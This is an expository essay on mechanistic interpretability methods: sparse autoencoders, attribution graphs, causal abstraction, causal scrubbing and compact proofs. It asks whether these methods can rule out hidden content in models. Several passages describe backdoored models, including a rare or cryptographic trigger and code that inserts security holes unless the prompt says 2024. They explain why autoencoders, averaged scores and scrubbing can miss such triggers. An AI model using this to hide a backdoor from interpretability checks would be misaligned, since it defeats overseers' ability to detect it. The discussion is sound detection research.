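Researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to try to list features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and other researchers soon applied the method to much larger models.

An autoencoder usually works at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. In its basic form it takes the activations there, a long list of numbers *a*, and computes

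$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step produces the strengths *f* of all the dictionary's features, and ReLU turns any negative strength into zero. The second step adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths, to give a reconstruction *â*. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to make the squared error small while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero on any one input. The difference *a* − *â* is the remainder.

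To find out how much the remainder matters, researchers replace *a* with *â* at that layer, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

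Papers often convert the loss into a percentage called "loss recovered", which can make a poor reconstruction look very good. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, and that the loss rises to 3 with the reconstruction and to 13 if the researchers replace the activations with zeros. The reconstruction has then recovered

$$\frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} \approx 91\%$$

of the loss. But deleting the activations wrecks the model, so almost anything looks good by comparison.

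A more informative measure is the amount of computation needed to train a model that predicts text as badly as the patched one. Loss falls slowly as training computation increases. Suppose it is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation, roughly as early studies of large models found. Then a model with a loss of 3 instead of 2 needs only about 1/3,300 of the computation, since 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300. By this measure, a reconstruction that recovers 91% of the loss discards nearly all the improvement from the last stages of training.

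In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the original activations with its reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. An interpretability researcher who compared published results around that time knew of no better score, and guessed that for most autoencoders the equivalent was between 1% and 10% of the original model's computation. With the illustrative numbers above, a tenth of the computation would mean a loss of about 2.24, and the researchers could have reported that they had recovered 98%.

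The figure shows that the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct contributed a lot to GPT-4's performance. Filan's precaution of deploying only the reconstruction would have meant giving up most of the benefit of training GPT-4. The figure does not mean that the autoencoder missed nine-tenths of GPT-4's features. The conversion depends on a scaling curve that is hard to pin down, and the missing part might be a few important features or millions of minor ones. The test also inserted only one autoencoder, at one layer. Tracing a circuit requires reconstructions at several layers at once, and the damage may add up.

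### Error terms in attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, includes the remainder in the diagram it produces. This diagram, called an attribution graph, shows which features influenced which others on the way to the output for one prompt. The method uses transcoders, relatives of autoencoders that read the input to the model's MLP blocks and predict the blocks' output as a combination of a few features.

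Because the predictions are imperfect, the researchers calculate the difference between the true and predicted outputs at each word position in each block, and add it back as a fixed number, the error term. They also hold fixed which words attend to which. On that prompt, the patched model then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the influences on each feature add up to its total input. For example, a feature with a total input of 10 might receive 4 from one earlier feature, 3 from another and 3 from an error term.

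In the graph, arrows lead out of an error term but none lead into it. The 3 units are real and the graph shows where they go, but nobody knows what produced them. Including the remainder is more honest than leaving it out, because readers can see how much of an answer depends on unexplained numbers. But the exact match with the original model is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms guarantee a match however bad the transcoders are. If most of the influence on an output runs through error terms, the graph explains very little of that output. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to those words and not others, because the attention pattern is held fixed.

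Anthropic's researchers said their circuit-tracing graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao counts circuit tracing as ambitious work but says it gives up some rigour to work on the largest models.

### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Gao's own team at OpenAI took the opposite course in 2025 and gave up size for rigour. They trained new transformers that had less to untangle, instead of trying to untangle an ordinary one. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore connected to only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as many parts as they could while keeping good performance, and studied what was left.

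One task was to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The model needed two neurons in its first layer, one that detected any quotation mark and one that distinguished single marks from double. A later attention component then copied the opening mark's type to the end of the quotation. This mechanism is small enough for a person to keep in mind and check each connection.

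Gao compares these circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which explained how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and did not cover the MLP blocks. The sparse models' circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity needed about half a dozen channels and neurons. OpenAI also made a fairer comparison, with ordinary models that predict text equally well, and found that the sparse circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

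The team estimates that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one with the same ability. Making the weights sparser lowered capability. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. Gao's next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. He hopes that patterns found in small models will make larger ones easier to understand, and that a sparse model could be linked to part of an existing model to explain that part.

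Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are much less interpretable than those in the circuits his team isolated. The isolated circuits show that parts of a network can be very readable, but they are not a representative sample of the rest. This is a problem for anyone who wants every part accounted for, because there is no reason to expect hidden content to be in the readable parts, such as the circuit for quotation marks.

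### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Even a perfect reconstruction of the activations would not guarantee that researchers had found the right parts. The individual neurons reconstruct the activations with no error, but they are often impossible to interpret. A less obvious example is a language model with directions for a thousand animals within a fifty-dimensional space, whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is then one setting of the fifty attributes.

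Some circuits in this model look up facts about elephants. Others read only size, for houses as well as animals. A dictionary that lists the animals can reconstruct these activations perfectly, but a circuit that reads size will then have a thousand small connections, one to each animal. A dictionary that lists the attributes also reconstructs them perfectly, but then the elephant circuit has fifty connections. If the dictionary lists both and each set supplies half of the reconstruction, both circuits become messy. The model uses both sets of features, and no single dictionary of activations can show them the way its circuits use them.

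Weight decomposition starts from the circuits' side. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), both from 2025, researchers split the weights themselves into simple pieces. SPD writes each layer's weight matrix as a sum

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

in which each piece reads one direction, *v*, and writes to another, *u*. A second network estimates how important each piece is on each input. During training, the researchers randomly shrink the pieces with low estimates and check that the output stays the same, while a penalty pushes the estimates down. If it works, the pieces add up to the original weights, and only a few of them matter on any one input. In the animal model, the method should be able to find one piece that reads "elephant" and another that reads "size", since nothing requires the two to belong to the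 same dictionary.

This approach is appealing as a way to rule out hidden content because the pieces must sum to the whole network, leaving almost nothing in the weights unaccounted for. But some content can still go unexplained, because researchers may have a complete set of pieces without understanding all of them. The importance estimates also depend on the inputs used in training, so a piece that matters only when a rare trigger appears may seem never to matter. The 2025 papers tested the methods mainly on small networks whose workings the researchers already knew, which is a sensible way to begin but provides little evidence about how the methods would work on GPT-4.

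### From a small remainder to nothing hidden

Even if all these methods improved until they explained 99.9% of a model on every measure in use, the last 0.1% could still hide something important. In the toy network, the remainder is one input in 65,536, and it contains everything the operator of the safety valve needed to know.

Training an autoencoder favours common features over rare ones. If a feature is active on a fraction *p* of inputs with strength *s*, adding it to the dictionary lowers the average squared error by roughly *p* × *s*². A feature of strength 1 that is active on one input in a hundred lowers the error by about 0.01. A backdoor trigger of strength 1,000 that is active on one input in a billion lowers it by about 0.001, so if the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the common feature. A trigger that never occurs in the text used to train the autoencoder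 doesn't lower the error at all. A dictionary of limited size will therefore tend to leave out features like the trigger of a planted backdoor.

Conversely, a large remainder may contain nothing dangerous. GPT-4 may have performed much worse with its reconstructed activations mostly because it had lost many minor facts, such as the names of small rivers. So we can't tell what the unexplained part does from its size.

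Defenders of the ambitious view reasonably reply that researchers can study the remainder as well as measure it. If a simple function of the input can predict the error, then the error contains something the dictionary missed, not just random noise, and researchers can train further features on it. They can also sort inputs by how much the output changes when the reconstruction replaces the original, and examine the inputs with the largest changes first. In the toy network, that sorting would put the pair 201 and 77 at the top, provided somebody had run it. Filan suggested going further and retraining each module of a network to match the researchers' account of it more closely. He hoped that the remaining errors would then be unrelated to one another and would make the network a little worse at its job rather than catastrophically wrong.

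The choice of what to count also matters. Suppose the toy network has 40 units, and a researcher has explained 37 of them. Of the other three, one responds to 201, one responds to 77, and one combines the two. These three make up 7.5% of the units but account for only about 0.02% of the variance in the output. A researcher who measures the remainder by its effect on outputs will probably stop here. One who has to find a purpose for every unit will keep going and discover the exception without having to guess the pair.

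Large networks don't usually have spare units devoted to a trigger. Because of superposition, a trigger could be spread thinly over thousands of neurons that also do ordinary work, leaving no unexplained unit to notice. The ambitious programme therefore needs either a way of splitting up a network that separates the trigger from everything around it, or a proof that whatever is left unexplained can't change the output by much. Filan's trigger, the factors of RSA-2048, would be especially hard to find because no input anyone could construct would make the unexplained part look unusual. Only an account of the weights could reveal it, and in January 2026 researchers were still publishing collections of small networks, with fewer than 1,500 weights each, that nobody had interpreted.

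## The view that an explanation must survive interventions

Nobody can yet explain every weight in a large network, but researchers can test the explanations they have by interfering with the network while it runs. Many of them hold that an explanation counts only if it correctly predicts the results. The lenient view also relies on Woodward's what-if questions, but mostly applies them to inputs, such as a higher income on a loan application. In this view, the questions are about the inside of the network, such as what the output would have been if certain units had held different values.

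### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, like the one that seemed to find a dog-head detector. If a probe can tell from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular, the activations must contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

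Philosophers commonly set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, influence the network's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. A probe's success is evidence only for the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the pattern and observe how the network behaves.

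The simplest intervention is to switch a component off, which researchers call ablation. This can miss components that have a backup. If either of two units is enough to trigger a warning, switching off just one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Activation patching is more precise, and it takes three runs. In the first, a language model completes "The capital of France is" and the researcher records its activations. In the second, it completes "The capital of Germany is". In the third, the model gets the Germany sentence again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one recorded in the France run. If the model answers "Paris", that component carried information about the answer and the model used it.

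A successful patch shows that a component matters, but an explanation usually also describes the steps the network goes through and their order. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore measure faithfulness by how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's at each layer, on some range of inputs.

### Causal abstraction

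The most developed theory of how to test the intermediate steps is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer it as a common language for the field, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The theory treats the network and the explanation as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the explanation always has the same effect as changing the part of the network that the interpretation map pairs with it.

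Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and somebody claims that it first computes *a* + *b*, stores the result in a particular group of units, and then adds *c*. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the values in that group, which should represent 9. She then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replaces the group's values with the recorded ones. If the claim is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

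An output of 12 rules out several other accounts of what the units hold, but not all of them:

| What the units hold | Output with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output with values from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* only | 9 | 9 |
| the final total | 15 | 18 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

A network that computed *b* + *c* first would also output 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. The outputs match because (4, 5, 6) exceeds (1, 2, 3) by the same amount in the first and last places. Taking the values from (4, 5, 9) instead distinguishes the two accounts. Much therefore depends on which interventions people try, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify them.

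In practice researchers run many interventions and report a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions whose outcome matches the prediction}}{\text{interventions performed}}$$

If each of the three numbers is a single digit, there are 1,000 inputs and so a million ways to pair one input to run with another to copy from. The formal definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) averages over all million pairs. The paper uses a graded score because a perfect match is unlikely for networks that do complicated tasks.

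A network can get every answer right and still do badly on this score. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with four possible inputs. The network handles all four correctly, so its outputs alone give no reason to doubt the proposed explanation. The explanation has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 possible interventions. The network departs from the prediction on six of them, so it scores 81.25%.

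The score is still an average, so it can hide a rare exception just as an ordinary test can. A researcher who copies the units that hold the first number between random runs of the toy network is no more likely to find 201 and 77 than someone who tries random inputs.

She can do much better if she goes through the units to choose her interventions. Suppose she runs 1,000 random inputs and records the highest value each of the 40 units reaches. She has about a 96% chance of seeing the units for 201 and 77 each become active at some point, though almost certainly not together. She then forces every pair of units to their highest recorded values at once. This takes only 780 trials, and the output drops to 0 in one of them. Interventions can therefore expose content that depends on how two harmless-looking parts combine, even when nobody has found an input that activates both.

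This is an advantage over testing inputs, but a language model has far too many pairs of features for anyone to try them all. Forcing arbitrary units on together also produces states the network never reaches by itself. In the toy network, a unit for "the first number is 201" and a unit for "the first number is 90" can never both be active in normal use, so a strange output from that pair would be a false alarm.

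### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes something that should matter and checks that the output changes in the right way. A researcher can also change everything that should not matter and check that the network's behaviour stays the same. A 2022 series of posts from an AI safety organisation, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, starts from the observation that any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. The test then goes as follows:

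1. Write the explanation as a diagram of steps, and say which part of the network carries out each step.
2. For each part, say which differences between inputs matter to it. Two inputs that agree on these should be interchangeable as far as that part is concerned.
3. Run the network on an ordinary input, but give each part the activations it had on some other input, picked at random from those that agree on what matters. Parts that the explanation leaves out get activations from any input at all.
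4. Do this across a whole dataset and measure how much worse the network performs.

The network that adds three numbers outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). According to the explanation, the first group of units depends only on *a* + *b*, so we can replace its values with those from (3, 0, 7), which has the same sum. We can also replace the values of the units for *c* with those from (8, 8, 3). The output should still be 6. If somebody had wrongly claimed that the first group depends only on *a*, the test would have allowed values from (1, 9, 4), and the output would have changed to 13.

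In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood describe the method as a way to evaluate claims about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. They used it to refine their account of how a small language model completes repeated sequences, like the A B C A B example, and how another small model judges whether the parentheses in a sequence balance.

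Scrubbing is better than most tests at checking what an explanation leaves out, because it scrambles all of it at once. If the omitted parts mattered on the dataset, performance should fall, but some false explanations still pass.

Errors can cancel across inputs. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on every input, and scrubbing raises it to 2.5 on half of them and lowers it to 1.5 on the other half. The average is still 2, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about every input. Researchers can catch this by comparing the losses on each input.

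Errors can also cancel inside the network, which is worse for anyone looking for hidden content. Imagine a model in which one part pushes towards inserting a security hole into code, and a second part pushes back just as hard unless the prompt gives the year as 2024. On a dataset that never mentions 2024, the two always cancel. Whether an explanation that leaves out both parts passes the test can then depend on how the tester samples their activations. If both activations come from the same substitute input, they still cancel and the explanation passes. If they come from two different inputs and the strength of the push varies between inputs, they no longer cancel, and the test reveals the omission.

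Finally, an explanation can pass because it rules out very little. If every difference between inputs matters to every part of the network under the explanation, the tester has nothing to swap, and the network performs exactly as before. A high score is impressive only if the explanation allowed the tester to scramble a lot.

### Whether a rock can add

Both tests depend on the interpretation map. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) states that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment between the two. Philosophers have known for decades that some maps make such a claim empty.

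In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements any computation if we may freely choose which physical states count as which computational states. For example, a program might go through the states A, B, A, B over four minutes. A rock warming in the sun is in a different physical state each minute, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. The same method works for any finite run of any program, so it seems that the rock can also add and play chess.

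David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that this map covers only what the rock happened to do. A computer that runs the program would still have followed it if it had started in a different state, and nobody has shown that the rock would have. He conceded that this requirement was not enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial inside could meet it for any program that takes no input. He therefore also required that the program's state have separate parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object.

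Causal abstraction originally met both of Chalmers's requirements. Interventions test what the network would have done in other states, and in the strictest version of the theory each variable in the explanation has its own set of neurons. But networks often spread a feature over many neurons, so researchers relaxed the second requirement. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* presents distributed alignment search, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, each of which can be a mixture of all the neurons. The method then swaps some of these coordinates between two runs and converts the result back.

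Researchers find these coordinates with a training procedure, which adjusts the conversion until as many interventions as possible come out the way the explanation predicts. This solved a problem that *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes in earlier methods. People had to guess where in the network to look, and could miss a structure if they guessed wrong. But it also means that researchers now select the map because it makes the explanation pass. In the original method the conversion could only be a rotation, which limited how much the map could help.

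### What an unrestricted map can do

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved their theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that any network can match any algorithm, by letting the conversion be any reversible function. They assumed that:

- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, as with texts or digital images;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
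- at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

The network that adds three numbers illustrates the proof. The map gives every new coordinate a code number that identifies the entire input. When the researcher copies one coordinate from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the copied coordinate still identifies (4, 5, 6) and an untouched one identifies (1, 2, 3). When converting back, the map looks up the explanation's prediction for this combination, 12, and supplies activations that make the network output 12. The network doesn't have to compute *a* + *b* anywhere, because the sum is already built into the map. The map could do the same for an explanation that adds *b* + *c*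 first.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all their inputs distinct. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold well in practice. More importantly, the theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. Constructing such a map requires perfect information about the network and amounts to an extreme form of overfitting, so one might hope that no training procedure would find one from a limited number of examples.

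### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The experiments cast doubt on that hope. The first used a small network with three layers of 16 units. Its input was four short lists of numbers, and its task was to determine whether checking the first two lists for a match gave the same result as checking the last two. The natural explanation is that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

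With rotations, this explanation fitted the first two layers much better than the third. A researcher might have concluded that the network had stopped storing the two answers by the third layer. With a flexible map (a separate, reversible ten-layer neural network), the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. More worryingly, the most flexible maps scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

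Another small network had to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where each letter stands for a match between two lists. This is logically the same as "q and (p or r)", but the intermediate steps are different. In the later layers, rotations gave higher scores for the second version than for the first, which scored close to 50%. The flexible map gave nearly perfect scores for both.

When the proposed algorithm began by storing an exact copy of the first list, it fitted poorly, scoring around 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues think the flexible map was too small, since the information seemed to be present in the activations. The experiments show that good fits are much easier to get than they should be, but they don't confirm that any algorithm will fit any network in practice.

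The larger experiment used four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was the one GPT-2 small did with Mary and John, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed explanation is that a model checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the name accordingly. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a flexible map, however, the explanation fitted all four models perfectly before they had learned anything. It could also fit the two smaller models after training, though less well.

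While the researchers trained a map on the smallest untrained model, the map's error stayed flat for a couple of thousand steps and then suddenly dropped. Neural networks sometimes learn a task this abruptly. The Pythia model's weights were fixed at random values throughout, which suggests that the map learned to tell ABAB from ABBA.

### What each reply assumes

Researchers who used probes had run into the same problem years earlier. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network itself doesn't compute. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success is due to the probe's capacity to memorise. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech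 and 95% on arbitrary labels, the 97% is weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech. A simpler probe that scores 94% and 65% provides much better evidence. Other researchers have since applied control tasks to interventions, but probe researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations. This assumes that networks store information linearly, as directions that add together. The Pythia results give this assumption some support. The largest model began to learn the names task around training step 3,000, and the linear map's score rose with the model's ability, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's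 own accuracy, so it may have learned some of the task itself.

Other evidence counts against the assumption, at least in its simplest form. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. A defender can treat a circle as a single two-dimensional feature, which a linear map can still pick out. But some studies report that models encode parts of grammar in ways that only a non-linear method recovers well. A search for hidden content that uses only linear maps may therefore miss what the network stores non-linearly, and switching to more flexible maps risks finding content that isn't there.

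Even a linear map can give a false result. Suppose one unit is 1 when the answer should be "Juana" and −1 when it should be "Kristi", but no later part of the network uses it. A second unit makes the model favour "Juana" when active, but it normally stays at 0. The diagonal direction between these two units seems to store the answer, because its value follows the first unit. When a researcher copies this value from a "Juana" sentence into a "Kristi" sentence, the first unit moves from −1 to 0 and the second from 0 to 1, and the model outputs "Juana". The intervention changes the answer only by activating a unit that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2024. Others replied that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as errors depends on what one means by a cause.

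Researchers can penalize complicated maps instead of banning them, and accept a more complicated map only if its better fit outweighs the penalty. This assumes that the network's own way of storing information is simple by whatever measure they choose. The Pythia results are encouraging here too. In the largest model, only the eight-layer map fitted well at every stage of training, but by the end maps with one or two layers also fitted perfectly. Training seems to have made the information easier to extract. But nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy and decide, for instance, whether a one-layer map that scores 95% is better than a four-layer map that scores 100%.

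Penalizing complex maps also works badly when the explanation is short. In the three-number example, a map can give a misleadingly good fit with the one-line rule "add the first two numbers of one input to the last number of the other", without a table of a million entries. So it would make sense to compare the map's complexity with that of the explanation. If the map is complex enough to contain the whole explanation, a good fit is weak evidence that the network contains it too.

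A more demanding reply is that the map must work on cases unlike those used to find it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the flexible map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model it still fitted perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. I think this is the paper's best result for defenders of interventions, because the test finally separated a model that could do the task from one that could not.

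This reply assumes that the network stores new cases in the same way as familiar ones. It also requires researchers to know which kind of novelty matters, since new sentences alone had not been enough. And it can't help much with a rare trigger, because if neither the training cases nor the test cases contain the trigger, a map can generalise perfectly and the explanation will still leave the trigger out.

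Researchers can also fix the map in advance and change the network to fit it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced a way to do this, called interchange intervention training. Researchers decide which units should hold which variable, perform the swaps during training, and adjust the network's weights until the outputs match what the explanation predicts. Because the map is already fixed, they can't tailor it to the result. But they must be able to train the network, and they learn about the new network rather than the one they started with. The new network could also have learned some other behaviour that the swaps never triggered.

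Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, would restrict the map by meaning instead of by complexity. They accept only translations that preserve concepts, just as translating "black" as "noir" keeps the same set of objects under the new word. A map that did the addition itself would have trouble meeting this condition, because its coordinates would stand for entire inputs rather than for something like "the sum of the first two numbers". This assumes that the network's concepts match ones people already have, which was not true of the transformer that learned modular addition with Fourier transforms, at least until someone recognised the waves it was using.

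## The view that an explanation must yield a proof or an estimate

A flexible interpretation map can contain computation that nobody counts. One way to count it is to measure how much computation an explanation saves. Anyone can measure a network's accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding it. On the strictest formal view, people understand a network to the degree that their explanation lets them prove, or at least estimate, how it behaves with less computation than running it on every input would take. A map with every answer built into it would not help, because checking the map would take about as long as running the network.

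Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. They write a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number *b*. They also prove mathematically that, whatever the weights are,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\text{score}(x)] \ge b$$

where score(x) is 1 if the network gets input x right and 0 if it gets it wrong, so that the average on the left is the accuracy. The length of the whole proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

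A wrong explanation can produce a low *b* but not a false guarantee, because the inequality holds for any weights. Two such programs need no explanation. One always returns 0, which is correct but useless, and the other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation should allow a bound close to the true accuracy with a fraction of that computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical account of how to judge work in this field, points out that the method tests accuracy and simplicity together, and that it works on explanations however researchers found them.

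### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues chose a task much like the toy network's. A transformer with one layer, one attention component and no MLP block reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, few enough to run them all and compare the proofs with the actual results.

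The researchers analyzed one network and found a simple mechanism. The attention component attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention a number receives by about 3.4. The component then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the list hardly matters, since accuracy stayed at about 99.9% when they set the part of the attention that depends on position to zero.

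From this account they built 102 proof strategies. One of the best relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network answers correctly on the lists 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7, then roughly speaking it must also answer correctly on 50, 12, 31, 7, because the average of the influences of 12 and 31 can't be worse than the worse of the two. The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different values (the largest, the last and one other), so the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

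The results below are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different values | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Bound the network's parts separately, with a correction | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| Bound the parts separately, without the correction | 34.9% | about 2 million |

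The programs that need the least computation give such weak guarantees because they take the worst value of each part separately, even where no single list could produce those values together. The correction uses the knowledge that some parts vary a lot with one of the numbers and very little with another. This understanding doubles the guarantee for about the same amount of computation. Among certain proofs of similar length, the bound was also tighter for networks whose attention more closely matched the simple account.

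The researchers tested the strategies on another 604 networks, including some that had to find the largest of 20 numbers. Testing a network on every possible list of 20 would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The second proof in the table still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, in under two minutes. But they could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, apparently because they didn't understand how the weights produce it.

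### Why small errors compound

A proof has to hold even if the activations that the explanation leaves out take the most damaging values they could. Causal scrubbing instead replaces those activations with randomly chosen ones, and it can miss two parts that cancel each other on the test data. A proof that leaves those parts out closes this gap because it has to allow for the possibility that they don't cancel.

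The same caution makes proofs about large networks very hard. Suppose a hundred parts of a network each differ from their explanation by 0.01, in unrelated directions. The errors will mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.1. Someone who can't prove that they cancel has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads the runner-up by 0.5, the network will almost certainly still pick the right answer, but the proof fails.

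Depth makes this worse. If a layer can multiply an incoming error by up to *K*, and the explanation of that layer is itself off by up to δ, then the error bound ε after layer *l* is

$$\varepsilon_l = K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta$$

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty, though the actual errors may stay tiny throughout.

Gross and colleagues had this problem with a single layer. Multiplying several matrices gives the strength of attention between two numbers. When the researchers simplified the product of these matrices, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix first and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They call these structureless errors and suspect that many networks have no short, readable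 explanation for why such errors don't build up.

### Two rival explanations put to the test

Proofs have been most useful so far in a dispute about small networks that combine shuffles. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five cards and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing them in turn. The set of rearrangements is called a group, and this kind of network is called a group-operation network.

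In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda offered four lines of evidence that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the result back. Stander and colleagues recreated the setup for *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but concluded that the neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the first card to third place. They supported this with interventions.

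Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third account and compared it with the coset account by means of proofs. The method goes as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes.
2. For each pair of rearrangements, work out the smallest lead the right answer could have in the idealised network.
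3. Work out how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than that difference. On those pairs the real network must be right.

For example, if the right answer leads by 5 and the difference can't reduce that lead by more than 3, the real network gets that pair right. If the difference could reduce the lead by 8, the proof doesn't show whether the network gets the pair right.

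Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which were 100% accurate. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every one. The new explanation gave a guarantee of nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Computing these guarantees took about a third as long as running every pair. According to the new explanation, the matrices move a fixed set of points among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners. Because of this symmetry, a single run of the idealised network is enough to check its accuracy on all 14,400 pairs.

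Both earlier teams were partly right. Wu and colleagues prove that an individual set of a neuron's input weights has the new structure when both of the earlier descriptions fit it. But neither team explained how the neurons combine, which is one way content can stay hidden. The interventions had not exposed this gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network they knew could not work by cosets, the results were in the same direction as before.

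The proofs also exposed gaps in the new explanation. When the researchers inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that 45 of the 100 did not work quite as they had proposed. Some lacked the neurons for certain pairs of points. Yet all 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so testing those descriptions would not have revealed the difference.

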